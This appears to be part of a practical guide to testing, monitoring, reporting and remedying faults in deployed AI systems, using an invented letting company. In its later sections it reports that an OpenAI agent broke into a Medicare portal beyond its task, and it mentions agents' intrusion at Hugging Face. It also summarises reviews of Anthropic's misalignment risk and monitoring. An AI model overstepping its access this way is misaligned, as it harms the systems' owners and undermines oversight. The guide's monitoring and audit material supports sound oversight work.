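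An independent auditor can provide part of this view before an authority gets involved. If the supplier's customers all accept the same auditor, the auditor can examine all their data under a duty of confidentiality and tell each customer only whether the software passed. The auditor's finding is more reliable than a certificate from the supplier, which has an interest in the result.

The letting company should not ask rivals which software they use or how they respond to its recommendations. The Willow Bridge and Pinnacle settlements prohibit those managers from agreeing with competitors to use a particular product, and a conversation about pricing software could become evidence of an agreement between competitors. A company that suspects its supplier is pooling confidential rents should stop sending data, keep its records and speak to a competition lawyer.

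## How often to test and when a change is real

The company in the invented letting example now has tests in six areas and can't run all of them every day. If it tests too rarely, a fault can harm tenants for months before anyone notices, but constant testing will produce so many apparent breaches by chance that staff may start to ignore them.

### Choosing an interval

The NIST workshops did not settle how often it is best to test, but a company can mostly work out an interval by asking how fast the risk can change, how much harm builds up before a test detects it, what the test costs, and how soon the true answer is known.

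Security needs to be tested more often than changes in the mix of applicants, because attackers can find a new way in overnight, while the mix usually changes over months.

Numbers make it easier to weigh the harm from a fault against the work of testing for it. Suppose an update raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 7%, adding 1,000 wrong answers a month. On average, half an interval passes before the next test, so about 500 tenants get an extra wrong answer with monthly tests and about 115 with weekly ones. If marking 400 replies takes 20 hours, testing weekly instead of monthly takes about 800 more hours a year. If one such fault occurs each year, that is about two hours of extra work for each wrong answer avoided, which is well worth it for questions about gas leaks but not for questions about parking.

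This calculation assumes that every test catches the fault, but a test of 400 answers usually misses a rise to 7%. Marking 100 answers a week takes about as much work as marking 400 a month and lets staff check the results sooner, provided they use a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks.

Frequent testing doesn't help if the true outcome is known only much later. Arrears take a year to establish, so the company gains nothing by comparing scores with arrears every week, but it can check for missed first payments every month.

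### Events that should trigger a test

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt update | Rerun the fixed tests for every function that uses the model |
| New data source | Test for leaks and hidden instructions, and check who owns any rent data |
| New tool | Order the system to misuse it and see whether the software blocks the order |
| Incident | Recreate the failure, test the fix and add the case to the fixed tests |
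| Change of law | Correct the reference answers, then rerun the questions they affect |

Teams can easily underestimate the effect of changing a prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction that the company added to its programming tool on 16 April 2026 to make answers shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt.

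### When the supplier changes the model

Some customers agree to automatic updates without realising it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* explains that an "auto-updated alias" for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, so a company that uses the alias switches models whenever Google releases a new stable version. It can avoid this by requesting a *pinned version*, a specific release that the supplier promises not to change.

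Pinning a model version is worthwhile, but it doesn't remove the need to test. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse, even though Anthropic had not meant to change the model. According to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, and the company said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

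Customers can check for unannounced changes themselves. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words of a reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggested that the model or the equipment running it had changed. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them among OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

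Some tests for model changes need the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, but only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a method that needs only the model's reply. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two first words, because even a small change to the model tends to alter how often each word appears. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had switched customers to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

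Neither method shows whether the new model is better or worse, so the company should run its fixed tests after an alert. Most of the suspected changes also remain unconfirmed.

Suppliers eventually withdraw pinned versions too. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get only two weeks. In June 2026, OpenAI set 11 December as the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-5. Customers need to test the replacement while the old version is still running, to compare both on the same questions. OpenAI also scheduled its own testing platform, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, so the letting company should keep its test questions and past results somewhere it controls.

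The contract with the software firm should require notice of updates, a version number in every log entry, and a period when both the old and new versions are available.

### A calendar for the letting company

These intervals are invented, like the company. The events listed earlier trigger extra tests.

| How often | Test | Main reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | Scan replies for other tenants' data, and pass messages that suggest a risk of suicide to a person | Harm can be immediate |
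| Every hour | Check whether the underlying model has changed | Changes come without notice, and the check costs very little |
| Every week | Mark 100 random replies and read all replies about gas | Errors quickly reach many tenants or endanger a few |
| Every month | Rerun the fixed questions, attacks and privacy tests, and compare approval rates between groups | The company needs enough decisions to compare |
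| Every three months | Run paired tests for bias, and change rivals' data in the rent software | Most changes come with updates, which trigger their own tests |
| Every year | Compare scores with arrears, and hire a red team and an outside auditor | Outcomes arrive late, and skilled people are expensive |

### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when a system is exactly at its limit. If the company tests 30 independent measures this way, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If it tests one measure every week for a year, the chance is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

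A system well inside its limit causes far fewer false alarms. If 4% of answers are wrong, a test of 1,600 answers will almost never suggest that the rate is above a 5% limit. But a test for any difference, such as between two ethnic groups or between this month and last month, still has the full 5% false-alarm rate.

The company can reduce false alarms in three ways, but each makes it miss more real breaches. The comparison below assumes that each of the 30 measures is an error rate with a limit of 5%, tested on 1,600 cases. The false-alarm column assumes that all 30 are exactly at the limit.

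| Method | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of missing a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Test each measure at the 5% level | 79% | About 5% |
| Use a stricter threshold of 0.17% | About 5% | About a third |
| Control the false-discovery rate at 5% | About 5% | About a third if one measure has risen, about a tenth if ten have |
| Confirm each alarm with a second sample | About 7% | About 10% |

The stricter threshold is 5% divided by 30. It is simple, but the company pays for it with many missed breaches.

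The *false-discovery rate* is the expected share of alarms that are false. To control it, staff calculate a *p-value* for each measure, which is the chance of a result at least this bad if the system were exactly at its limit. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a threshold equal to its position in the list × 5% ÷ 30, the number of measures. They then raise an alarm for the last measure whose p-value is no higher than its threshold, and for every measure before it. The threshold therefore loosens when many measures look bad at once, so the method is useful after an update that may have damaged several functions.

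For most of the company's measures, a second sample is the best choice. Staff draw new cases only for measures that failed, which means one or two extra samples a month even if all 30 measures are at their limits. The cases must be new, because marking the same replies again would not show whether the first sample failed by chance. Waiting for a second sample delays action, so if the first includes dangerous advice about gas, staff should act on it immediately and collect the second sample afterwards.

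Cutting the number of measures would also reduce false alarms, but it could hide faults that affect only one kind of question. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated declines in quality and found that a test pooling all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic. Separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same amount of checking.

### A test that staff can check after every case

Staff who mark 100 replies a week will want to check the total every Friday. With an ordinary significance test, each check is another chance of a false alarm. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that anyone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to get one eventually.

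A *sequential test* allows staff to look after every case. To test a limit of 5% against an error rate of 7%, they start a running score at 1 and update it after each answer:

- wrong answer: multiply the score by 0.07 ÷ 0.05, or 1.4
- right answer: multiply the score by 0.93 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.979

Staff raise the alarm if the score reaches 20. With 28 wrong answers out of 400, the score would be about 4.5, so they would carry on marking. If errors continued at the same rate, the score would pass 20 well before the 1,600th answer.

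The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often staff look. If exactly 5% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is:

0.05 × 1.4 + 0.95 × (0.93 ÷ 0.95) = 0.07 + 0.93 = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Imagine 100 gamblers who each start with £1, can't go into debt, and stop if they reach £20. Because the game is fair, they still have £100 between them on average, so on average no more than five of them can have £20. In the same way, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, the average multiplier is below 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds.

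At a true error rate of 7%, the natural logarithm of the score rises by an average of about 0.0038 per case. The alarm is raised when it reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 800 cases on average, or about two months of marking. Half of all runs would raise the alarm within about 650 cases, but about one in nine would need more than 1,600.

Larger failures show up sooner. Zhou and colleagues used related tests for audits in which the tester chooses each case after seeing earlier results, and they sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 cases. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proposes the same kind of test for classifiers in use. Staff could check the test after each prediction or at the end of each shift.

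The test is slow to detect a decline that follows a long good period. If 4% of the first 1,600 answers were wrong, the score would fall to about 0.00001, and a later rise in the error rate to 7% would take about 3,800 more cases to detect. Staff should therefore restart the score from time to time. Each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm, so if the company restarts every six months, it should set the alarm at a score of 40 instead of 20. The chance of a false alarm over the year then stays at or below 5%, and a rise to 7% takes roughly 1,000 cases to detect.

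The 5% guarantee also requires a random sample of replies and correct marking. If a language model marks the replies, a change in that model can raise the score even if the quality of the replies hasn't changed.

### Sequential tests on mortgage models and AI graders

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) used data on 1.3 million loans to run sequential tests on models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model can underestimate total early repayments even if it still identifies the right borrowers. Xu therefore tested the total separately from the link between borrowers' scores and early repayment.

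Between January 2016 and August 2025, the test of the total first raised an alarm in January 2018, and the test for a serious weakening of the link never raised one. A more sensitive test, which looks for any change in the link, signalled a weakening in April 2018 for a model that nobody had retrained since 2015, and a strengthening in August 2019 for a model retrained every year. With results like these, a team could correct the predicted total first and investigate the older model's scores separately. The letting company could face the same choice if rising rents pushed more tenants of every kind into arrears.

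Xu also tracked monthly AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers. About 78% of the variation in the retrained model's AUC from 2004 to 2015 would have occurred even if the link between scores and repayment had stayed constant. The 95% interval is wide (57% to 100%), but a team that investigated every dip would probably have wasted much of its time. Xu used historical records, so the study doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would have improved decisions.

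Li tested a way to detect changes in an AI grader. Staff mark a fixed set of answers once, and the grader marks the same answers at regular intervals. The answers and the human marks never change, so a shift in the gap between the grader's marks and the human ones must come from the grader. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the grader stricter instructions. An ordinary test repeated after every new result gave false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. These experiments used existing datasets, but the letting company could copy the method with a few hundred replies that staff have already marked.

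### What to automate and what needs people

Software can run the fixed tests, send known attacks, update the running scores and check for changes in the supplier's model. People have to decide what counts as a correct answer, mark samples, check the AI grader and read complaints.

Computing is cheap compared with staff time. At the prices Li used, a strong model could grade all 50,000 of the letting company's monthly replies for about $78. Li's method, which grades every reply with a cheaper model and a sample with the strong one, would cost about $50. A less sensitive version would cost about $16, but saving $62 a month does not justify missing more faults. At three minutes a reply, staff would spend about 27 hours a month marking 100 replies a week and reading 100 about gas each month.

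According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost and that a shortage of AI experts can leave blind spots. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a developer who tried to run a standard set of tests on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because of the cost, which was only $5 a day.

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) reviewed thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and concluded that they relied on documents and lacked automation and continuous monitoring. Lupo, Vo and Locke were proposing their own automated framework, so they had an interest in finding this gap, but their criticism is fair for checks that software can do reliably.

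Automated tests were not enough in another of the Claude Code cases. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Users' reports helped the company find the fault, but confirming the cause took more than a week. The letting company could make a rise in complaints easier to spot by recording them as a share of messages and keeping a running score for them too.

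The company also needs someone to respond to the alarms. If nobody works at weekends and the software can't switch to a safe alternative by itself, an hourly check that detects a new model on Friday night is no more useful than a check on Monday morning. The company should pay for someone to be on call for gas and suicide risk, but wrong answers about parking can wait until Monday.

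## Reporting gaps between results and limits

Whoever responds to an alarm needs to know what failed, by how much, and who is already dealing with it. A *gap report* gives this information in a page or two. Staff should write one whenever a result is not clearly within its limit, using the same format each time so that readers can compare one month with another.

### Four outcomes

Some tests are inconclusive and others never take place, so "passed" and "failed" don't cover every case. The examples below are invented and use the letting company's 5% limit for wrong answers.

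| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | The whole confidence interval is below the limit | 62 wrong answers out of 1,600 |
| Undecided | The interval includes the limit | 28 out of 400 |
| Over the limit | The whole interval is above the limit | 112 out of 1,600 |
| Not tested | There is no usable result | Nobody marked the replies in Polish |

An undecided result needs a deadline for staff to mark enough answers to settle it. Otherwise they may treat it as a pass for months.

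"Not tested" is the easiest outcome to leave out, because staff may not know what they have missed. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed transcripts that the company found only in August 2026, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. To avoid such omissions, the letting company should compare its tests with a complete list of its systems, functions, languages and logs.

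Staff should also correct old reports. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

### The letting company's report

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Message service, model version 4.2, in use since 2 March |
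| Test and sample | Staff marked 1,600 random replies sent from 2 to 29 March |
| Result | 112 wrong, or 7.0% (95% interval 5.9% to 8.4%) |
| Limit and its source | 5%, set by the directors in January because staff used to get 6% wrong |
| Outcome | Over the limit, by about 2 percentage points |
| People affected | About 3,500 wrong answers a month, 1,000 more than the limit allows |
| Likely cause | Suspected: the 2 March update. Of the 112 errors, 60 concern deposits |
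| Interim measure | Staff answer all questions about deposits |
| Owner | Head of tenant services |
| Deadline | Confirm the cause by 10 April and choose a remedy by 17 April |

Given the confidence interval, the excess could be between about 430 and 1,700. The report also gives the total number of wrong answers, because the 2,500 that the limit allows also misinform tenants.

Recording the source of the limit makes it harder to relax the limit unnoticed. If next month's report gives a limit of 8% "agreed with the supplier", the directors can ask why it changed. Describing the cause as "suspected" also helps prevent a guess from becoming accepted fact as the report passes between managers.

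### Who should receive it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides responsibility for the most serious risks into ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, explains that providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The letting company could divide responsibility the same way. The head of tenant services would own the risk, a risk manager would monitor it, the directors would oversee them both, and an auditor would check that the arrangement works.

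The owner should get every report on the day staff write it, because the owner can act fastest. But the owner may have targets for cutting costs or answering more messages, so testers should also send the report directly to the risk manager, who needs the authority to stop the system without the owner's agreement. If the owner hasn't responded within two working days, the matter should go to the directors automatically.

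Directors need to hear immediately about any failure that could seriously injure someone. A quarterly summary is enough for the rest, as long as it includes the undecided results and the missing tests.

The supplier needs the version number and the questions that failed, with tenants' personal details removed. Other customers may have the same fault, so the letting company's contract should also require the supplier to pass on faults that those customers report.

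Tenants who received wrong answers should get a correction. Staff can identify only the 112 whose replies they marked, and should write to those tenants first. They can then check all the replies about deposits since 2 March, which contain most of the known errors.

### When the law requires a report

The law does not usually require the company to report a test result over its own limit. The reporting duties below depend mainly on an event, such as an injury or a data breach. The company would share the 7% result only with the supplier and the affected tenants. But if one of the 1,600 replies revealed another tenant's arrears, the company would have a data breach, even if the overall error rate were within its limit.

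*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines for reporting "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California and New York require large developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which in California include a death or injury caused by losing control of a model.

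| Law | Trigger | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority | 15 days after becoming aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | The same | 10 days after becoming aware |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same | 2 days after becoming aware |
| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
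| GDPR | Data breach likely to cause a high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | The state | 72 hours |

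The deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act are maximums. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The article will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

These periods begin before the investigation is finished. If an employee finds the leaked arrears at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the company should plan to report by 4 p.m. on Monday. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a letting company that discovers a serious incident in its scoring system should tell the software firm the same day.

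Engineers investigating a fault may destroy evidence of its cause. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Saving an exact copy of the system and its logs is a sensible first step.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the draft includes a reporting template and addresses overlaps with other EU laws. Some serious events may still fall outside the rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that a July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

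### Why cartel cases are a race

Competition law, by contrast, gives a company that has taken part in a cartel a strong reason to report it first. Under the US leniency programme, the first company to report and cooperate can avoid criminal charges, while later ones generally can't. Employees can now earn rewards for reporting too, so the company also has to report before they do. In January 2026 the US Justice Department paid its first whistleblower reward in a competition case, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions.

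In its analysis of Glad's speech, DLA Piper advises companies to be able to decide whether to seek leniency "in days, not weeks". Engineers and data scientists can see how pricing software works, so many people could report it. The software also leaves logs and records of every change to its settings, which investigators can obtain.

Suppose a test shows that the letting company's rent software uses a rival's confidential rents. The tester should tell a competition lawyer that day rather than wait for the monthly report. The result doesn't prove an illegal agreement, but the lawyer needs time to find out whether there was one before someone else goes to the authorities.

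### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

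| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
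| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

The email arrived 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 55 days to record the incident, which was a failure of monitoring, and the remaining 29 days were a failure of reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 would have required a first report by 27 August.

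OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. That makes the incident less harmful than a leak of medical records but doesn't justify the delay, because the agency was unknowingly running a vulnerable portal. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that prime minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long".

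OpenAI caused further delay by sending its offer of a briefing and evidence to an address meant for tips from the public. A phone call to the agency's security centre, which is staffed day and night, would probably have reached someone within minutes. The letting company should keep an up-to-date list of contacts at its suppliers and regulators, and treat a report as delivered only when a person has confirmed receiving it.

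Services Australia has also been slow to report its own problems. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency had known about 117 of them for at least 50 days before reporting them.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An organisation that writes its own gap reports may judge itself too kindly, even when it reports on time. In October 2026 METR published an outside review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as low.

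In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating but not with all the reasons for it. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

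A low risk rating that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Suppose the letting company rates its refund agent as low-risk because the agent can pay out at most £50. If the company raises the maximum to £2,000, it needs a new assessment, even if the agent has never made a mistake. A risk report should therefore state which facts the rating depends on.

The review was fairly brief, and METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader terms for later reviews, under which a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and METR would publish its results.

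METR had much more access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Any company that commissions a review should grant at least that right, or readers can't tell how much is missing.

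Some critics doubt that such reviews can restrain a developer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR's criticism of the risk report is some evidence of independence but not of authority, since a reviewer that a company can dismiss may find a problem and still be unable to stop the company.

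Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Unless the developer says what result would disprove it, the claim that "the risk is low" is much harder to check than the claim that at most 5% of a letting company's answers are wrong.

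### Proposals for audits of advanced AI

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts regularly verify the safety and security claims of leading developers, using confidential information. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. To show how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels:

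- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI.
- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would provide still more assurance but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

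An audit finding would expire automatically when one of its main assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Directors would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shorter version. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence by disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and setting standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, as the US already has for auditors of company accounts.

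Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. The levels are still useful to buyers, because "independently audited" can describe anything from reading a company's own report to months of access to its staff and systems. The letting company could ask its suppliers what the auditor saw and which changes would mean the findings no longer apply.

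### The incentive not to look

If a tenant loses money because of wrong advice about a deposit and sues, the March gap report could become evidence. It shows that the company knew about the 7% error rate and when it found out. A company that never tested would have no such document, so managers may be tempted not to test or to keep the results vague.

Not knowing about a fault isn't a safe defence either, since the FTC's case against Rite Aid included an alleged failure to test. A report that shows a serious fault and no response is the worst document to have in court, but one that shows a prompt response is evidence of care.

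*Legal privilege*, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court, is one way to reduce the risk. Its supporters argue that people look harder for faults and discuss them more honestly if an opponent can't read what they write. But privilege doesn't generally protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into a routine test report doesn't make the report privileged. In 2020, a court ordered the US bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Too much secrecy can also keep results from the engineers who need them to fix faults. The company should keep its gap reports factual, circulate them normally, and ask its lawyers for separate advice on liability.

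A *safe harbour* protects an organisation from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. US lending law has a narrow one, which lets a lender keep the results of some voluntary discrimination tests confidential but requires it to take corrective action if a test shows a probable violation. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in pretend customers, and excludes analysis of existing loan files. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice, provided these don't leave a gap in liability. If every tested system were immune, a company could run one weak test and the people it harmed would have no claim.

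*Compulsory disclosure* makes it harder for companies to benefit from not testing, because those that haven't tested have to say so. It also lets customers compare suppliers and warns others who use the same system. But published details can help attackers or competitors, and companies may choose easy tests if they have to publish every result. A duty to disclose is also weak when companies decide whether it applies to them, as happened with New York City's law on hiring tools.

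The best arrangement would combine required disclosure with limited confidentiality. Companies should have to report serious harm quickly. For systems that can seriously affect people, they should also have to publish the limit, the test result and any missing tests. Results of voluntary tests that go beyond these requirements could stay confidential if the company fixes the problems it finds. But it should not be able to withhold facts an injured person needs to bring a claim, such as which version of the system gave the advice and when the company learned the advice was wrong.

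## Acting on gaps

Under the invented letting company's March gap report, the head of tenant services has until 17 April to choose a remedy. The options range from a small correction to permanent withdrawal. Stronger remedies usually protect people sooner but cost more, and a company need not try the weaker ones first. If the system gives dangerous advice about gas, staff should take over gas messages at once and look for the cause afterwards. If it gets the office opening hours wrong, staff can correct the error while the system keeps running.

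It is easier to make good decisions before anything has gone wrong. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written for developers of the most advanced models, recommends committing in advance to specific measures at each risk threshold and being ready to pause if those measures are not in place. The letting company could write down similar commitments on one page.

### Remedies in order of force

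**Correcting the cause** removes the fault and leaves tenants with the full service. It fails if staff mistake a coincidence for the cause, and it can take months if the fault is in the supplier's model.

**Adding a safeguard.** Adding a filter is quicker than changing the model. Suppose a filter stops 80% of wrong replies and also holds back 5% of correct ones. At March's error rate, it would stop 2,800 of 3,500 wrong replies a month, but staff would also have to deal with 2,325 correct replies it held back. The filter leaves the original fault in place, so new kinds of error can get past it.

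One way to act on a gap is to **narrow the system's use**. In the March sample of 1,600 replies, 60 of the 128 about deposits were wrong. The other 1,472 contained 52 errors, or 3.5% (95% confidence interval 2.7% to 4.6%), so the system would be within its 5% limit if it didn't answer deposit questions. Staff should confirm this on a new sample, because they chose to exclude deposits after seeing where the errors were. Narrowing fails if the software can't recognise the excluded questions, such as "When do I get my money back?", which is about a deposit but doesn't mention one.

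Requiring **human review** is one way to act on a gap, because a person can notice circumstances that the system ignores. But reviewers often approve whatever it suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

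The letting company can detect this problem from its own records. If 6% of scores are wrong and reviewers overturn only 2%, they miss at least two-thirds of the errors, even if every change they make is correct. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the score should help. Staff can also mix 50 scores they know to be wrong into a month's work and count how many the reviewers catch.

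**Returning to an earlier version** is often the best response to a bad update, because staff already know how the old version performs. It won't work if the supplier has shut that version down or the fault has another cause, and it will reopen any security hole the update closed. The company should rehearse the switch and measure how long it takes.

**Suspending the system** stops new harm while staff investigate, but people then have to do its work. At five minutes a message, answering 50,000 messages a month would take about 26 full-time staff. A suspension also needs conditions for restarting, or commercial pressure will determine when it ends. After its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one on 28 August.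 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such run.

**Permanent withdrawal** is right when no affordable fix brings the risk within the limit. The FTC's order requires Rite Aid to stop using a biometric system in that situation. Withdrawal fails to protect people if customers keep running their copies, or if the company replaces the system with a similar one and tests it no better.

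None of these remedies reverses past decisions. If the scoring system wrongly rejected reliable applicants, the company should find them and offer to reconsider.

### Article 20 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 20* applies when a provider has reason to think a high-risk system it has released does not comply with the AI Act. The provider must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its authorised representative.

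In the Act, *withdrawal* means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. *Recall* means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider that only withdraws a system can therefore leave existing deployers using it.

If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also inform the market surveillance authorities and any outside body that certified the system. *Article 20* takes effect on the same dates as the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

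A system that exceeds the provider's own limit doesn't always break the law, because the provider may have chosen a stricter limit than the Act requires. But suppose the software firm in the letting example set a limit of 8% to meet the Act's testing requirement, and finds that 11% of reliable applicants now get a low score. It would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a breach. Fixing only the complaining customer's copy would not be enough if other customers had the same version.

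### Finding the cause and checking the fix

The March report lists the 2 March update as the suspected cause. To check, staff send the same 300 deposit questions to the old and new versions. The old version gets 6 wrong and the new one 140, so the update is almost certainly responsible. The update changed both the model and the software that searches the company's documents, so testers restore the old version of each separately. The errors disappear when they restore the old search software. The new software had been retrieving an out-of-date guide to deposits.

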